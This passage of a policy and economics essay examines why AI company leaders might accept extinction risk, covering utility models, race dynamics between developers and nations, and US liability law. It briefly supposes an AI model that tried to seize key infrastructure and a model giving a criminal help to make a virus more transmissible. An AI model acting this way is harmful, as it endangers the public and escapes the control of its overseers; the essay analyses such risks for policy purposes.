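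The argument therefore depends on how many of the precautions against extinction are also cheap ways to prevent smaller accidents. The two risks can be correlated and still need different precautions, just as storms bring both lightning and floods but a lightning rod does not keep water out of a house. Trout casts doubt on a large overlap by pointing out that many experts question whether gradual improvements to current safety methods will be enough for much more capable systems. If those experts are right, a company could buy every precaution that its $20 billion risks justify and still lack the ones that matter most for preventing extinction.

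Some improvements could make the largest accidents worse. Trout observes that unreliable models are slow to enter high-stakes work, such as the core activities of banks. Suppose a developer cuts its model's chance of a serious failure from 2% to 0.5%, but banks then rely on the model so heavily that a failure would cost $2 trillion instead of $20 billion. The expected harm rises from $400 million to $10 billion. The owners of a $1 trillion company could bear all of a $20 billion loss but only half of a $2 trillion one.

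## The view that leaders are restrained because they would die too

The ceilings on a developer's share of the harm include only the money its owners could lose. Some people argue that the company's chief executive, directors, investors and staff also have a strong reason to be careful, regardless of the law or the company's wealth, because extinction would kill them too.

Matthew Barnett makes this argument in a comment on Sharpe's *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (2025), an Effective Altruism Forum essay. Sharpe blames the rush to build advanced AI on a coordination problem, in which everyone might prefer to slow down but nobody wants to go first. Barnett answers that a developer cannot push extinction onto others the way a factory sends its waste downstream, because the developer's own founders and employees live in the "blast radius". He also expects the main benefits of AI, higher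 incomes and earlier medical breakthroughs, to reach far more people than the first company to succeed. Because both the gains and the deaths would be spread so widely, he argues, each developer's private reasoning "already contains a big slice of the social calculus". On this view, developers move quickly because they think the risk is lower or the benefits greater than their critics do.

*The board of Alphabet would stop DeepMind to save the world*, a 2024 research note on the forum LessWrong, applies the idea to Google DeepMind and its parent company, Alphabet. In its scenario, an AI model has already tried and failed to take control of key infrastructure, and DeepMind is preparing what it expects to be its last training run. DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis convinces Alphabet's directors that going ahead would very probably kill everyone. The author expects the directors to leave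 the race whatever their rivals do, because they would die too. The author is unsure of the argument, however, and doubts that real directors will ever see the danger so clearly, partly because nobody will have tested their methods for estimating the risk of an unprecedented event.

### Why a small risk may not stop a leader

Alphabet's directors face almost certain death in that story, but a real decision is more likely to involve a small or uncertain risk. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), written mainly by Katja Grace, explains how someone could want humanity to survive and still choose to endanger it. In one example, a person must either deploy the largest model yet or try to call off the project. They believe that a large enough model will threaten humanity, but think there is only a 1% chance that this is the one. They care a lot about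 humanity's future, but less than ten times as much as they care about their career, which would be badly damaged if they called off the project.

Suppose a leader would lose half the value of their career by calling off a project that has a 1% chance of destroying humanity's future. If they valued that future ten times as much as their career, their expected loss from the risk would be only a tenth of a career, so they would go ahead. They would have to value it more than 50 times as much as their career before the risk stopped them.

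AI Impacts also expects that in many scenarios the extinction would come decades after the decisions that led to it. This weakens self-preservation as a restraint, because the leader enjoys the gains first. A leader with 40 years to live would lose only half of them in a disaster 20 years from now, and one with 15 years to live would lose none.

AI Impacts concludes that people acting for private gain will take more risk than is best for society, since most of the harm from extinction falls on others. But most of the benefits of AI might go to others too, as Barnett claims. Whether leaders take too much risk therefore depends on how much they would gain compared with everyone else, and on how much risk they would accept for that gain.

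### The largest risk a selfish leader would take

Consider a leader who cares only about their own life. Let *u(before)* be how good that life will be if they refuse a gamble, and *u(after)* how good it will be if they take the gamble and survive. Death counts as zero. If the gamble carries a probability *p* of death, it gives the leader *(1 − p)* × *u(after)* on average, so it is worth taking as long as this is more than *u(before)*. The largest risk the leader would accept is therefore:

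**p = 1 − u(before)/u(after)**

A gamble that would make the leader's life 25% better is worth a risk of up to 20%.

To use this formula for a gain in wealth, we need to know how much better a richer life is. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that an economics journal published in 2024, starts from the value that Americans place on staying alive. A year of life is worth about $250,000 to an average American, or six times the roughly $40,000 that the person consumes in a year. Let *c* be a person's consumption as a multiple of that average. Two of the formulas that Jones considers are:

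- **Logarithmic:** *u = 6 + ln c*, where *ln* is the natural logarithm. Every tenfold increase in consumption adds the same amount, about 2.3, however rich the person already is.
- **Capped:** *u = 7 − 1/c*. Extra consumption soon stops mattering, and no amount of it can raise *u* above 7.

Both formulas match what we know about the average American. In both, that person's life has a value of 6, and a 1% rise in consumption adds about 0.01. They differ in their curvature, which is how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

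Suppose a leader consumes $40 million a year, 1,000 times the average, and would consume ten times as much if the company's AI succeeded. With the logarithmic formula, *u* rises from 12.9 to 15.2, so the leader would accept a risk of death of about 15%. With the capped formula, *u* rises only from 6.999 to 6.9999, so the leader would accept a risk of about 0.013%, or 1 in 7,800.

| Who would gain tenfold | Largest risk, logarithmic | Largest risk, capped |
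| --- | --- | --- |
| Average person | 28% | 13% |
| Employee at 5 times the average | 23% | 2.6% |
| Leader at 1,000 times the average | 15% | 0.013% |

The leader's two answers differ by a factor of more than 1,000, although both formulas fit the average person equally well. Under the capped formula, the leader already has 99.99% of the best life that money can buy, so even infinite wealth would justify a risk of only 0.014%. To remove a 1% risk of death, the leader would give up 12% of their consumption under the logarithmic formula and almost 99% under the capped one. In the capped case, they would still have 14 times as much as the average person.

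Jones finds that the curvature of the utility function matters as much for society as a whole. Suppose AI raises economic growth to 10% a year and brings a 1% risk of extinction for each year people use it. With the logarithmic formula, the best choice is to use it for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer if they survive but carries a 1 in 3 chance of killing everyone. With the capped formula, the best choice is to stop after four and a half years, when the total risk is 4%. Jones points out that the logarithmic formula also implies society should accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. He finds this unappealing, which is a reason to prefer the capped formula, but nobody has measured how much people who already consume 1,000 times the average would value consuming more.

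Both formulas support the claim about Alphabet's board. Under the logarithmic formula, the leader would need to become about 400,000 times richer, consuming $16 trillion a year, to accept even a 50% risk of death. Under the capped formula, no amount of money would be enough. Leaders who believed that their next model would almost certainly kill them would therefore have little financial reason to build it.

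The gamble should be compared with what the leader would have without it, which may be more than they have today. If a safer product would triple the leader's wealth anyway, the largest acceptable risk under the logarithmic formula falls from 15% to 8%. Tom Houlden makes a similar correction in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, a summary and extension of Jones's paper. In one of his cases, allowing for 2% annual growth without AI cuts the best length of time to run AI from 37 years to 15.

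#### Power, fame and misjudgement

Leaders of AI companies may want things other than consumption. Many people who can already buy almost anything keep working hard, which suggests that they value something money does not buy. If fame, or the satisfaction of having built the technology, made a leader's life 5% better, it would justify a 4.8% risk of dying, about 370 times the 0.013% that the capped formula allows for the tenfold gain in wealth. The 0.013% figure is best read as the answer for a leader who only wants to consume more.

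In June 2025, Elon Musk said that AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that even if it was not, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen," according to *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The supplement also recounts an argument in which Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital forms of life. A director who held Page's view might not regard human extinction as a terrible outcome, though according to the note about Alphabet's board, this possibility is unlikely to change the board's decision.

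Yudkowsky and Soares think simpler human failings explain more of what leaders do. They describe inventors who wanted to live but misjudged the danger of their own work. The rocket pioneer Max Valier died in 1930 when an experimental engine exploded, and Thomas Midgley got lead poisoning from the lead he insisted was safe. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that many AI leaders are too optimistic, and that some do not really feel the danger they describe in public. The examples show that wanting to live can fail to protect people, but the two chose cases where it failed, so we cannot use the examples to estimate how often that happens.

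### Longer life

A longer life can justify a much larger risk than extra money can. Jones explains that longer lives and extinction are "in the same units" because both change how many years people live. Extra years therefore don't lose their value the way extra consumption does.

Jones calculates the largest one-time risk of extinction that society should accept for AI that raises growth from 2% to 10% a year. If utility has the same curvature as in the capped formula, the limit is 4.9%. It rises to 29% if the AI also halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years on average instead of 100. If utility is nearly logarithmic, the longer lives raise the limit from 35% to 57%. These figures depend on Jones's assumptions, and he does not claim that AI will double lifespans.

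The same reasoning applies to an individual leader. Suppose the leader consumes 1,000 times the average and has 40 years to live, and every year of life counts equally. One extra year would justify a risk of death of about 2.4% (1 − 40/41). That is 190 times the risk the leader would take for a tenfold gain in wealth under the capped formula. Forty extra years would justify a risk of 50%.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes this much further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), where he compares launching AI far more capable than people to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. If AI could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, people would live another 1,400 years on average instead of 40. Launching it would then lengthen the average person's life as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97%.

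But few people would risk their lives on those terms. Bostrom notes that most would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. One reason is that they may value extra years less when they already expect many. Adjusting for this with a typical estimate that Bostrom takes from health economics lowers the largest acceptable risk only from 97% to about 93%. Discounting the future has a larger effect, lowering the 97% to about 44% if people count each year as 3% less valuable than the one before, Bostrom's medium rate.

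These thresholds also compare launching immediately with never launching, but a leader may be able to wait while researchers make the system safer. Someone who would accept a 44% risk if the only alternative were never launching should still wait a year if that would cut the risk to 20%. In Bostrom's models, the best delay is often only a few months or years, because people keep dying of other causes in the meantime.

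### When a leader would choose as everyone else would

The prospect of a longer life would not distinguish leaders from other people if everyone could expect the same number of extra years. In Jones's model, *N* people each face the same extra chance of death and get the same growth in consumption when society runs the AI for longer. The total cost and the total benefit are both proportional to *N*, so *N* cancels out and the best choice is the same for eight billion people as for one of them.

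Suppose that AI would double everyone's consumption. Under the capped formula, an average person would accept a 7.7% risk of extinction in exchange. A selfish leader with average wealth would accept the same risk, because this leader would bear one eight-billionth of the deaths and receive one eight-billionth of the gains. Bearing only a tiny share of the harm does not distort a leader's decision if the leader's share of the benefits is equally tiny.

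Now suppose the leader's consumption would rise tenfold while everyone else's would double. The leader would accept a risk of up to 13%. If the actual risk were 10%, the leader would go ahead and everyone else would want to stop. The leader's share of the deaths has not changed, so the conflict comes entirely from the leader's larger gain.

Barnett cites Jones's model as a case where nobody can take the benefits of AI and leave the risk of extinction to others. This holds in the model because Jones assumes that everyone gets the same benefits, but real companies do not have to divide them that way. Founders may own shares worth billions of dollars, and a company that builds extremely capable AI first might gain great power over everyone else. Bostrom notes that participants in a successful launch might receive "disproportionate profits and glory". These participants might also get new medical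 treatments first, which would extend their lives more than other people's.

Jones expects people who already consume a lot to be much less willing to risk their lives to consume more. If AI doubled everyone's consumption, a leader at 1,000 times the average would accept a risk of only 0.007% under the capped formula, compared with 7.7% for the average person. Under the logarithmic formula, the figures are 5% and 10%. If leaders cared only about consumption and their own survival, they might be more cautious than the public would like. The worry that they will take too much risk depends on AI raising their consumption by a larger proportion than other people's, or on their wanting power and fame as well as money.

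### Staff with shares and older leaders

Barnett counts billions of dollars in AI company shares as another reason for restraint, because a catastrophe would make them worthless. This is a good argument for disasters that the shareholders would survive, but in an extinction they would be dead whether or not they had owned shares. In the formula, shares raise *u(after)* if the company succeeds but cannot lower the value of death below zero, so their owner would accept a higher risk of extinction.

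This effect could be stronger for staff than for a billionaire, because the money would still make a noticeable difference to an employee's life. An employee who consumes five times the average and would gain tenfold from shares in the company would accept a 2.6% risk under the capped formula, about 200 times the risk the leader would accept.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that an engineer might expect AI to kill everyone and still take the job, because refusing it would hardly change the odds. Suppose a company's work carries a 10% risk of extinction, and losing one engineer would reduce that risk by 0.001 percentage points. An engineer who would accept a 2.6% risk for the money has no selfish reason to quit.

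Age matters because older people have fewer years to lose. Suppose AI would give everyone another 20 years of healthy life. A leader who expects to live another 50 years would accept a 29% risk of extinction for this, but a leader who expects only 15 more years would accept 57%. Older leaders also have less time to wait for a safer system. Suppose a leader only wants to be alive when the benefits arrive, and a year's delay would cut the risk of extinction from 5% to 4%. The leader should wait if their chance of dying in that year is 0.2%, but not if it is 2%.

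Bostrom therefore expects the old, the sick and the poor to have more reason to favour an early launch than people who are healthy and comfortable. Most AI leaders are rich, so an older leader's age may be a reason to launch early while their wealth is a reason to wait. Bostrom also points out that an old person might want a later launch for the sake of a grandchild. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström, who is 58, describes Bostrom's paper as an argument for speeding up AI, a position he finds abhorrent. He worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65.

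### Disasters that leaders would survive

Self-preservation offers much less protection against a catastrophe that kills only some people. If AI caused a disaster that killed a million people chosen at random from around the world, a leader's chance of dying would be about 1 in 8,200. Covid-19 killed roughly 0.3% of Americans. If a developer took a 1% chance of causing an equally deadly pandemic, a leader with average odds of dying in it would face a personal risk of 0.003%. Even the cautious leader with the capped formula would accept that risk for a tenfold gain in wealth.

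Yet a 1% chance of another $16 trillion pandemic has an expected cost of $160 billion. The leader would also fear losing their stock, but the company's share of the harm already includes that loss. A leader who could stay home to avoid infection, or who had better medical care than most people, would face even less personal risk.

Some disasters might not kill the leaders. In another example from AI Impacts, someone can pay $100 for an AI lawyer or $10,000 for a human one. They believe that using AI lawyers is gradually moving resources out of human control, but their choice makes little difference, so they hire the AI. A company's leaders could profit from such systems for the rest of their lives and leave the consequences to younger people.

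### People who would never be born

For a selfish leader, a disaster that is certain to kill a random 10% of the population is as bad as a 10% chance that everyone dies, because both give the leader a 10% chance of death. Jones's model also treats them as equal, though he notes that many people do not. One important difference is that extinction would prevent all later generations from existing. Fear of death gives a leader no reason to count that loss, although concern for children and grandchildren might lead them to count some of it.

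Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, argues for faster development because it would bring better medicine and higher living standards to people alive today. He does not think the distant future should decide the matter, and he says people almost never ask about effects over billions of years when they discuss anything other than AI. If he is right to set future generations aside, a leader restrained by fear of death overlooks less of what matters.

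Counting future people can greatly lower the risk worth accepting. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that a planner who cares about everyone's welfare would give up a substantial share of consumption to remove even an almost negligible long-run risk of extinction, especially if the planner gives the future a lot of weight and AI speeds up growth. Jones finds that if AI brings infinite consumption but does not lengthen lives, giving the future more weight cuts the largest acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%, using the curvature of the capped formula. If the future counts fully, the acceptable risk falls to zero.

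But Jones gets the opposite result if AI also halves the death rate. Giving the future more weight then raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because later generations would live longer too. This result depends on adding up the welfare of everyone who would ever live, including the extra people alive at any given time because fewer die. Someone who rejects that way of counting need not accept the 91% figure. Still, the result means that concern for future generations does not always require more caution than a selfish person would choose.

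*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* reaches a clearer conclusion by asking only how to give humanity the best chance of surviving. Humanity faces a constant yearly risk of extinction from other causes, which a successful AI system would end. Waiting exposes people to that risk for longer but makes the AI safer. If the yearly risk from other causes is *λ* (lambda) and the risk from launching the AI falls by a fraction *r* each year, the best time to launch is when the AI's risk has fallen to:

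**λ / (λ + r)**

If the yearly risk of extinction from other causes (*λ*) is 0.1% and the risk that the AI kills everyone falls by 10% a year, humanity should wait to launch until the AI's risk is about 1%. A selfish leader would replace *λ* with their own yearly chance of dying. If that is 1%, and the leader expects successful AI to remove it, they would launch when the AI's risk was still about 9%. This leader wants to survive and has estimated every risk correctly, but would still launch at about nine times the risk that is best for humanity's survival.

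## The view that competition cancels the restraint

A leading developer that refuses to deploy a dangerous system removes the danger only if nobody else deploys one. Suppose its new system has a 10% chance of causing human extinction. If it doesn't deploy, there is a 90% chance that a rival will deploy an equally risky system, so the risk is still 9%. The total risk of deploying is 10%, but the added risk, meaning how much this one decision raises the chance of catastrophe, is only 1 percentage point.

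Someone who counts only the added risk, here 1 percentage point, needs much less reason to go ahead. A selfish leader would take a 10% risk of death only for a life at least 11% better, but a life 1.1% better is enough if the rival is ready to deploy anyway. For the owners of a $1 trillion company, the expected loss from deploying falls from $100 billion to $10 billion. Their share of the harm stays the same, because the expected loss that deploying adds for everyone else falls by the same proportion. But the other 9 points of risk no longer count against anyone's decision.

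If the developer thinks its own system carries an 8% risk of catastrophe, racing appears to lower the overall risk by 1 percentage point. Making this developer bear more of the losses from a catastrophe would then give it more reason to race.

These figures assume that the first system determines whether a catastrophe happens, perhaps because it is powerful enough to stop later ones from doing harm. If both systems would end up in use and could fail independently, deploying would add 9.1 points. If they shared a hidden flaw, so that either both failed or neither did, deploying would again add 1 point.

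### When every developer counts only the added risk

If the rival's behaviour is fixed, the added risk correctly measures what one decision changes. But the rival can make the same calculation. Suppose two developers each put the risk from their own system at 8% and the risk from the other's at 10%. Both would prefer that nobody deployed, yet each races to forestall the other. They cannot both be right about whose system is safer, and if the real figure is 10% for both, the world faces a 10% risk because each company thought it was reducing the risk. Each developer's expectation that the other will deploy also makes it more willing to deploy. If both systems carry a 10% risk, a developer that is 99% sure its rival will deploy counts an added risk of only 0.1 percentage points.

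A comment on the LessWrong essay *Marginal Risk is BS* considers three developers, each with an 80% chance of building a system capable of killing everyone. The first such system has a 90% chance of doing so. The total risk is 89%, and without any one of the developers it would be 86%. Each developer therefore adds less than 3 percentage points, and if each counts only what it adds, the three together account for less than 9 of the 89 points. The essay also points out that a developer can make each increase in risk look small by taking smaller steps at the same overall pace.

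A reply to Barnett's comment on Sharpe's essay argues that AI leaders add risk to get ahead of one another. They expect a disaster to kill them whoever causes it, and they tend to believe, partly out of self-serving bias, that their rivals are at least as dangerous as they are. Only the fastest get the power and the profits. A company whose models are months behind may lose money on sales while its competitors earn 50% margins. Each developer therefore accepts slightly more risk, which becomes the baseline for the next increase, and the least worried developer raises it for everyone.

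Barnett answered that most executives want ordinary profits, not control over their rivals. He agreed that competition speeds up AI, but doubted that it makes progress much faster than is best for society. He also argued that developers who really wanted a common slowdown would lobby for one, and he knew of none that did. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that Dario Amodei of Anthropic has since called for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research can catch up. Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon voiced support. Public support is not the same as lobbying, and some critics suspect that government limits would mainly protect the companies already in the lead. Still, these statements are some evidence that the leaders would choose a slower pace together than they choose alone.

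### Why the size of the catastrophe can drop out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models the extreme case, in which the rival will certainly deploy if the other player does not. The two players, such as the United States and China, are competing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do any intellectual work that people can. Each cares only about its average result, which depends on four quantities:

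- *W* is what a successful system is worth to the player that deploys first. The other player gets nothing.
- *k* is the cost of building it.
- *q* is the chance that it causes a catastrophe.
- *D* is what the catastrophe would cost each player.

The average results are:

**Deploying first: (1 − q)W − qD − k**

**Letting the rival deploy first: −qD**

The advantage of being first is the difference between the two lines, *(1 − q)W − k*. Neither player can avoid the cost of the catastrophe by waiting, so that cost is in both lines and drops out.

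Suppose a system costs $100 billion to build, would be worth $400 billion and has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe.

| | *D* = $5 trillion | *D* = $10 trillion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Result of deploying first | −$240 billion | −$740 billion |
| Result of letting the rival deploy | −$500 billion | −$1,000 billion |
| Advantage of being first | $260 billion | $260 billion |
| Smallest prize for which a player would race | $111 billion | $111 billion |
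| Smallest prize that would cover the first player's own expected losses | $667 billion | $1,222 billion |

Both players would do better if neither deployed, but each prefers going first to coming second. Tan calls the range of prizes between the last two rows the "suicide region", because players race there even though they expect to lose by racing. The region widens as *D* grows, so more of the launches are reckless. A worse catastrophe does not cause more launches, however, since the players race for any prize above $111 billion in both columns.

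A larger catastrophe speeds up the race if a player believes it is safer than its rival. If it puts its own risk at 8% and the rival's at 10%, going first seems to save it 2% of *D*. When *D* is $5 trillion, that is $100 billion, enough to cover the cost of building the system. The player would therefore deploy even if the prize were worthless. Tan expects that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race, and might accelerate it, unless governments responded by changing what the players stand to gain or lose.

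One such change is a private liability that falls only on the player that deploys an unsafe system. The player's own loss from the catastrophe does not deter it, because it expects to suffer that loss anyway. The liability must replace that loss and also cover the rival's, so Tan sets it at 2*D*. In the first column of the table, a liability of $5 trillion would raise the smallest prize worth racing for to $667 billion, the threshold that counts one player's losses. A liability of $10 trillion would raise it to $1,222 billion, the threshold that counts both players' losses. Tan accepts that nobody could put up such a sum against a global catastrophe, but argues that a smaller liability would still narrow the region.

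For companies, even 2*D* would be far too low. Two large countries bear a substantial part of the world's losses, but two $1 trillion companies can lose only $2 trillion between them. Tan's rule would then charge a developer $2 trillion for an extinction that costs $82,000 trillion.

The result also depends on the winner taking everything. If the second player received about 45% of the prize in the first column, the players would race only for prizes above $1,222 billion, just as they would with the full liability. If it received half, nobody would gain by going first. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) gives reasons why a winner might not keep the whole prize: rivals could reach advanced AI at nearly the same time, discover the methods independently or steal them.

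### When restraint can hold

A player can ignore the catastrophe completely only if its rival is certain to deploy. With a 90% chance that the rival deploys, as in the opening example, a player facing Tan's $400 billion prize would hold back if the catastrophe would cost it more than $26 trillion.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, study a race that has not yet begun. Two countries choose at the same time between careful and accelerated development. The first to build AGI gets *A* and the second gets *B*. A careful country has a chance *x*, below one half, of beating an accelerating one. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the extra danger. Accelerating is better whatever the other country does if:

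**(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c**

This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries race although both would be better off if neither did. If *c* is larger than the left-hand side, neither country gains by being the first to abandon restraint. Suppose that first place is worth $1,000 billion, second place $200 billion, and a careful country has a 25% chance of beating an accelerating one. Accelerating alone then gains a country $200 billion before the cost of the danger. With a cost of $300 billion, one country's average results are:

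| | Rival is careful | Rival accelerates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Be careful | $600 billion | $100 billion |
| Accelerate | $500 billion | $300 billion |

A country does better by being careful if its rival is careful. If the rival accelerates, the country does better by $200 billion if it accelerates too, however large the danger, because it faces that danger either way. The second column, where the rival accelerates, reproduces Tan's result. Tan says the two models differ because Abraham and colleagues consider the choice before a race, whereas in Tan's model the race is already under way.

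Each country's best choice therefore depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to race. With a danger of $300 billion, a country should race if it thinks there is more than a 1 in 3 chance that its rival will. With a danger of $2 trillion, it should race only if that chance is above 90%. A larger catastrophe can thus make restraint much more robust, but a country that is sure its rival will race should still race. For this reason, Abraham and colleagues stress ways for countries to verify what their rivals are doing. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, similarly describe a race to AI far more capable than people as a problem of trust, in which cooperation serves each country's own interests.

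Whether companies can maintain mutual restraint depends on how much of the catastrophe their decision-makers would bear. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher, calculates the risk above which such restraint becomes stable. If extinction is nine times as bad for a player as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. For owners who care only about money and could gain $9 trillion by winning or lose the $1 trillion their company is worth, the same formula gives a threshold of 90%. Leaders who fear for their lives might therefore keep an agreement even when breaking it would serve their shareholders' financial interests.

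Fudenberg and Koh find that the desire for profit can sometimes be enough to make competing firms hold back. In their model, two firms that want only profit can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. When their technology runs ahead of safety research, they risk a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. The firms race if the danger is low and slow down to let safety research catch up if it is high. In between, either can happen. Each firm has a reason to pause because it can see what its rival is doing and respond. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest systems for a time, because one firm can build a larger lead before the other notices.

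### Whether more developers make the race worse

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016), an early model of an AI race, mostly supports the view that more competitors mean more danger. Each team has some ability and chooses how many precautions to take. The team with the best combination of high ability and few precautions wins, and only the winner's precautions affect the chance of disaster. Suppose that teams don't know anyone's ability, that ability matters as much as precautions do, and that each team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The risk is then 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If the teams mind a rival's success only half as much, the risk is zero with two teams and 60% with five.

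Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reaches the opposite conclusion. Developers compete by loosening the restrictions on their systems, which makes them more powerful. Loosening the restrictions past some unknown point causes a catastrophe that hits everyone, so the loosest system alone determines the risk. Any developer with tighter restrictions can therefore loosen them to match that system and improve its chance of winning without adding risk. All developers end up with equally loose restrictions, at a level that depends only on the most reckless developer, the one that values winning most.

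Suppose two developers each value winning a tenth as much as avoiding the catastrophe. If being 1% looser than the other raises a developer's chance of winning from 50% to 57%, the lowest risk they can sustain is 42%. If it raises the chance only to 50.7%, the lowest risk is 7%. Neither developer values winning very much, so most of the risk in the first case comes from how much a small advantage improves the chance of winning.

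With ten such developers, the risk falls from 42% to about 34%. Polborn's simplified formula gives 21%, but at that level a developer would still gain by making its system 10% looser. Adding competitors reduces the risk because a small edge is less likely to beat nine rivals than one, while a catastrophe is just as bad for each developer however many others it kills. But this assumes the newcomers are no more reckless than the developers already there. A third developer that values winning half as much as avoiding catastrophe would raise the risk from 42% to 74%.

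The two models give different results because they differ in which system creates the danger. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team that cuts precautions creates danger only if it wins. With more rivals it wins less often, so it expects less harm to itself from cutting precautions. In Polborn's model, the system with the weakest precautions is dangerous whether or not it wins. The first assumption fits a race in which one system takes control of everything that follows, and the second fits a market in which several companies' systems are in use at once.

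Armstrong and colleagues also find that information can increase the risk. With two teams, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if each knows how able the other is, because a leader with a rival close behind takes fewer precautions. Fudenberg and Koh get a different result because the firms in their model can watch each other and slow down together, while the teams in Armstrong's model choose their precautions once.

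### How much competition speeds up development

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much faster developers could go when competing than when coordinating. In the model, three developers take their systems from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. If they race, they take 18 months and the risk of catastrophe is 75%. Under a shared limit on the computing power used to make models more capable, they take 69 months and the risk is about 4%. Gan chooses the limit that is best for the developers, without counting the public's losses. So in this model, developers could bear only a tiny part of the total harm and still want everyone to go much more slowly.

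The 18 months and the 75% are illustrative assumptions that Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan separates two reasons for the extra risk: each developer wants to beat the others to the prize, and each ignores the danger that its speed creates for the others. The contest for the prize accounts for about 65% of the gap in risk between racing and the common limit, or 44% if racing carries a 25% risk of catastrophe instead. Making each developer bear the losses it imposes on its rivals would therefore remove only part of the gap.

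Gan also finds that one developer slowing down alone achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partly. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which five AI developers and the chipmaker Nvidia signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits. Those audits could reduce the risk at a given speed, but the accord doesn't limit speed, so each developer still gains as much as before from going faster.

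## How much the law would make a developer pay

Fear of death, future profits and competition all affect how a developer responds to a possible loss. The size of that loss depends partly on *π*, the fraction of the harm that the law would make the developer pay for. Following one case through US law gives a rough idea of how large *π* is.

Suppose a criminal asks a developer's model how to make a virus spread more easily, gets useful answers and releases the virus. The outbreak costs the United States $16 trillion, the same as Cutler and Summers's estimate for Covid-19, and the victims and their families sue the developer. To recover anything, they have to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it was careless, and that its carelessness caused losses of a kind that courts compensate.

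### Whether the developer owed a duty

The victims could sue the developer under existing tort law. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that tort liability applies unless a law creates an exemption, and that no US law exempts software. Section 230 protects websites from liability for what their users post, but it does not cover software in general.

Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey reached a similar conclusion in a 2024 primer for the research organisation RAND, and *AI Liability* (barnoldlaw, 2024) reproduces their findings. Everyone, including AI developers, has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property.

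It is harder to hold a developer liable when a criminal uses its AI to harm people. According to the RAND primer, most American courts hold a defendant liable for carelessly enabling someone else's crime if the crime was reasonably foreseeable. But some courts require it to have been especially foreseeable, and some refuse to impose liability even then. States already disagree about this in cases involving guns and, according to the primer, may also disagree about AI. Ramakrishnan adds that courts hesitate to let juries second-guess ordinary sales, and so have not required car dealers to check whether their customers have driving licences.

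Developers' own warnings would make it hard for them to call this attack unforeseeable. In February 2025, OpenAI said its models were close to being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, and in June 2026 it reported that one of its models could. A developer could still reply that nobody had ever started a pandemic this way. But a 2025 California law would prevent it from using the model's autonomy as a defence there.

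### Proving carelessness

A developer that took reasonable care owes nothing under negligence, so *π* depends on what it did.

Courts give a lot of weight to what other companies in the industry do. The RAND primer says a developer that skips a precaution most of its rivals take, without an equally rigorous substitute, is more likely to lose in court. The same reasoning helps a developer whose precautions are normal for the industry, even if the whole industry takes too few.

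Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree about whether a developer would be liable if no known precaution would have worked. Weil argues that courts in negligence cases consider only whether a company took reasonable precautions while doing something, not whether it should have done it at all. On this view, a developer could release a model whose dangers nobody knows how to remove, and owe nothing. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing such a model can itself be negligent. He cites a Pennsylvania ruling that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He also found no case in which an AI developer had argued that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers all argued that they had taken reasonable care.

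The lawsuits so far suggest that victims can find evidence to challenge that claim. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after conversations with ChatGPT, alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety tests into a week to release a model one day before Google's. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly. In another case, against the chatbot company Character.AI, a judge refused to dismiss the claims, and the company and Google agreed to a settlement in January 2026. But these cases are about harm to a chatbot's own users, which is easier to connect to the developer than harm from a stranger's attack.

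The use of safety tests as evidence also gives developers a reason not to look for dangers. Ramakrishnan points out that these tests can help a company show that it was careful, but can also prove that it knew about a risk and ignored it. That could lead to punitive damages, which a court adds to ordinary compensation to punish a defendant. A developer that never tests its model for help with viruses leaves less evidence for victims to use.

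### Proving what caused the pandemic

The victims would first need to know where the virus came from. More than six years after Covid-19 appeared, scientists and governments still disagree about whether it came from an animal or a laboratory.

If investigators caught the criminal, the victims would still have to show that the criminal used this developer's model. The developer may have logs if the criminal used the model through its servers. It will have none if it published the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the criminal ran a private copy. Ramakrishnan notes that this gives developers a perverse reason to publish weights, which is the riskier way to release a model. Negligence law partly offsets this, because a jury may decide that publishing the weights was careless.

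The victims must also show that the developer's carelessness caused the harm, not just that the model helped. If they complain that the developer skipped a month of tests, they have to prove that the tests would have revealed the problem and that the developer would then have fixed it or held the model back. Weil sees this as a serious obstacle, since nobody can trace how a particular answer arose inside the model. The developer could also argue that the criminal would have found the same help in textbooks or from a rival's model.

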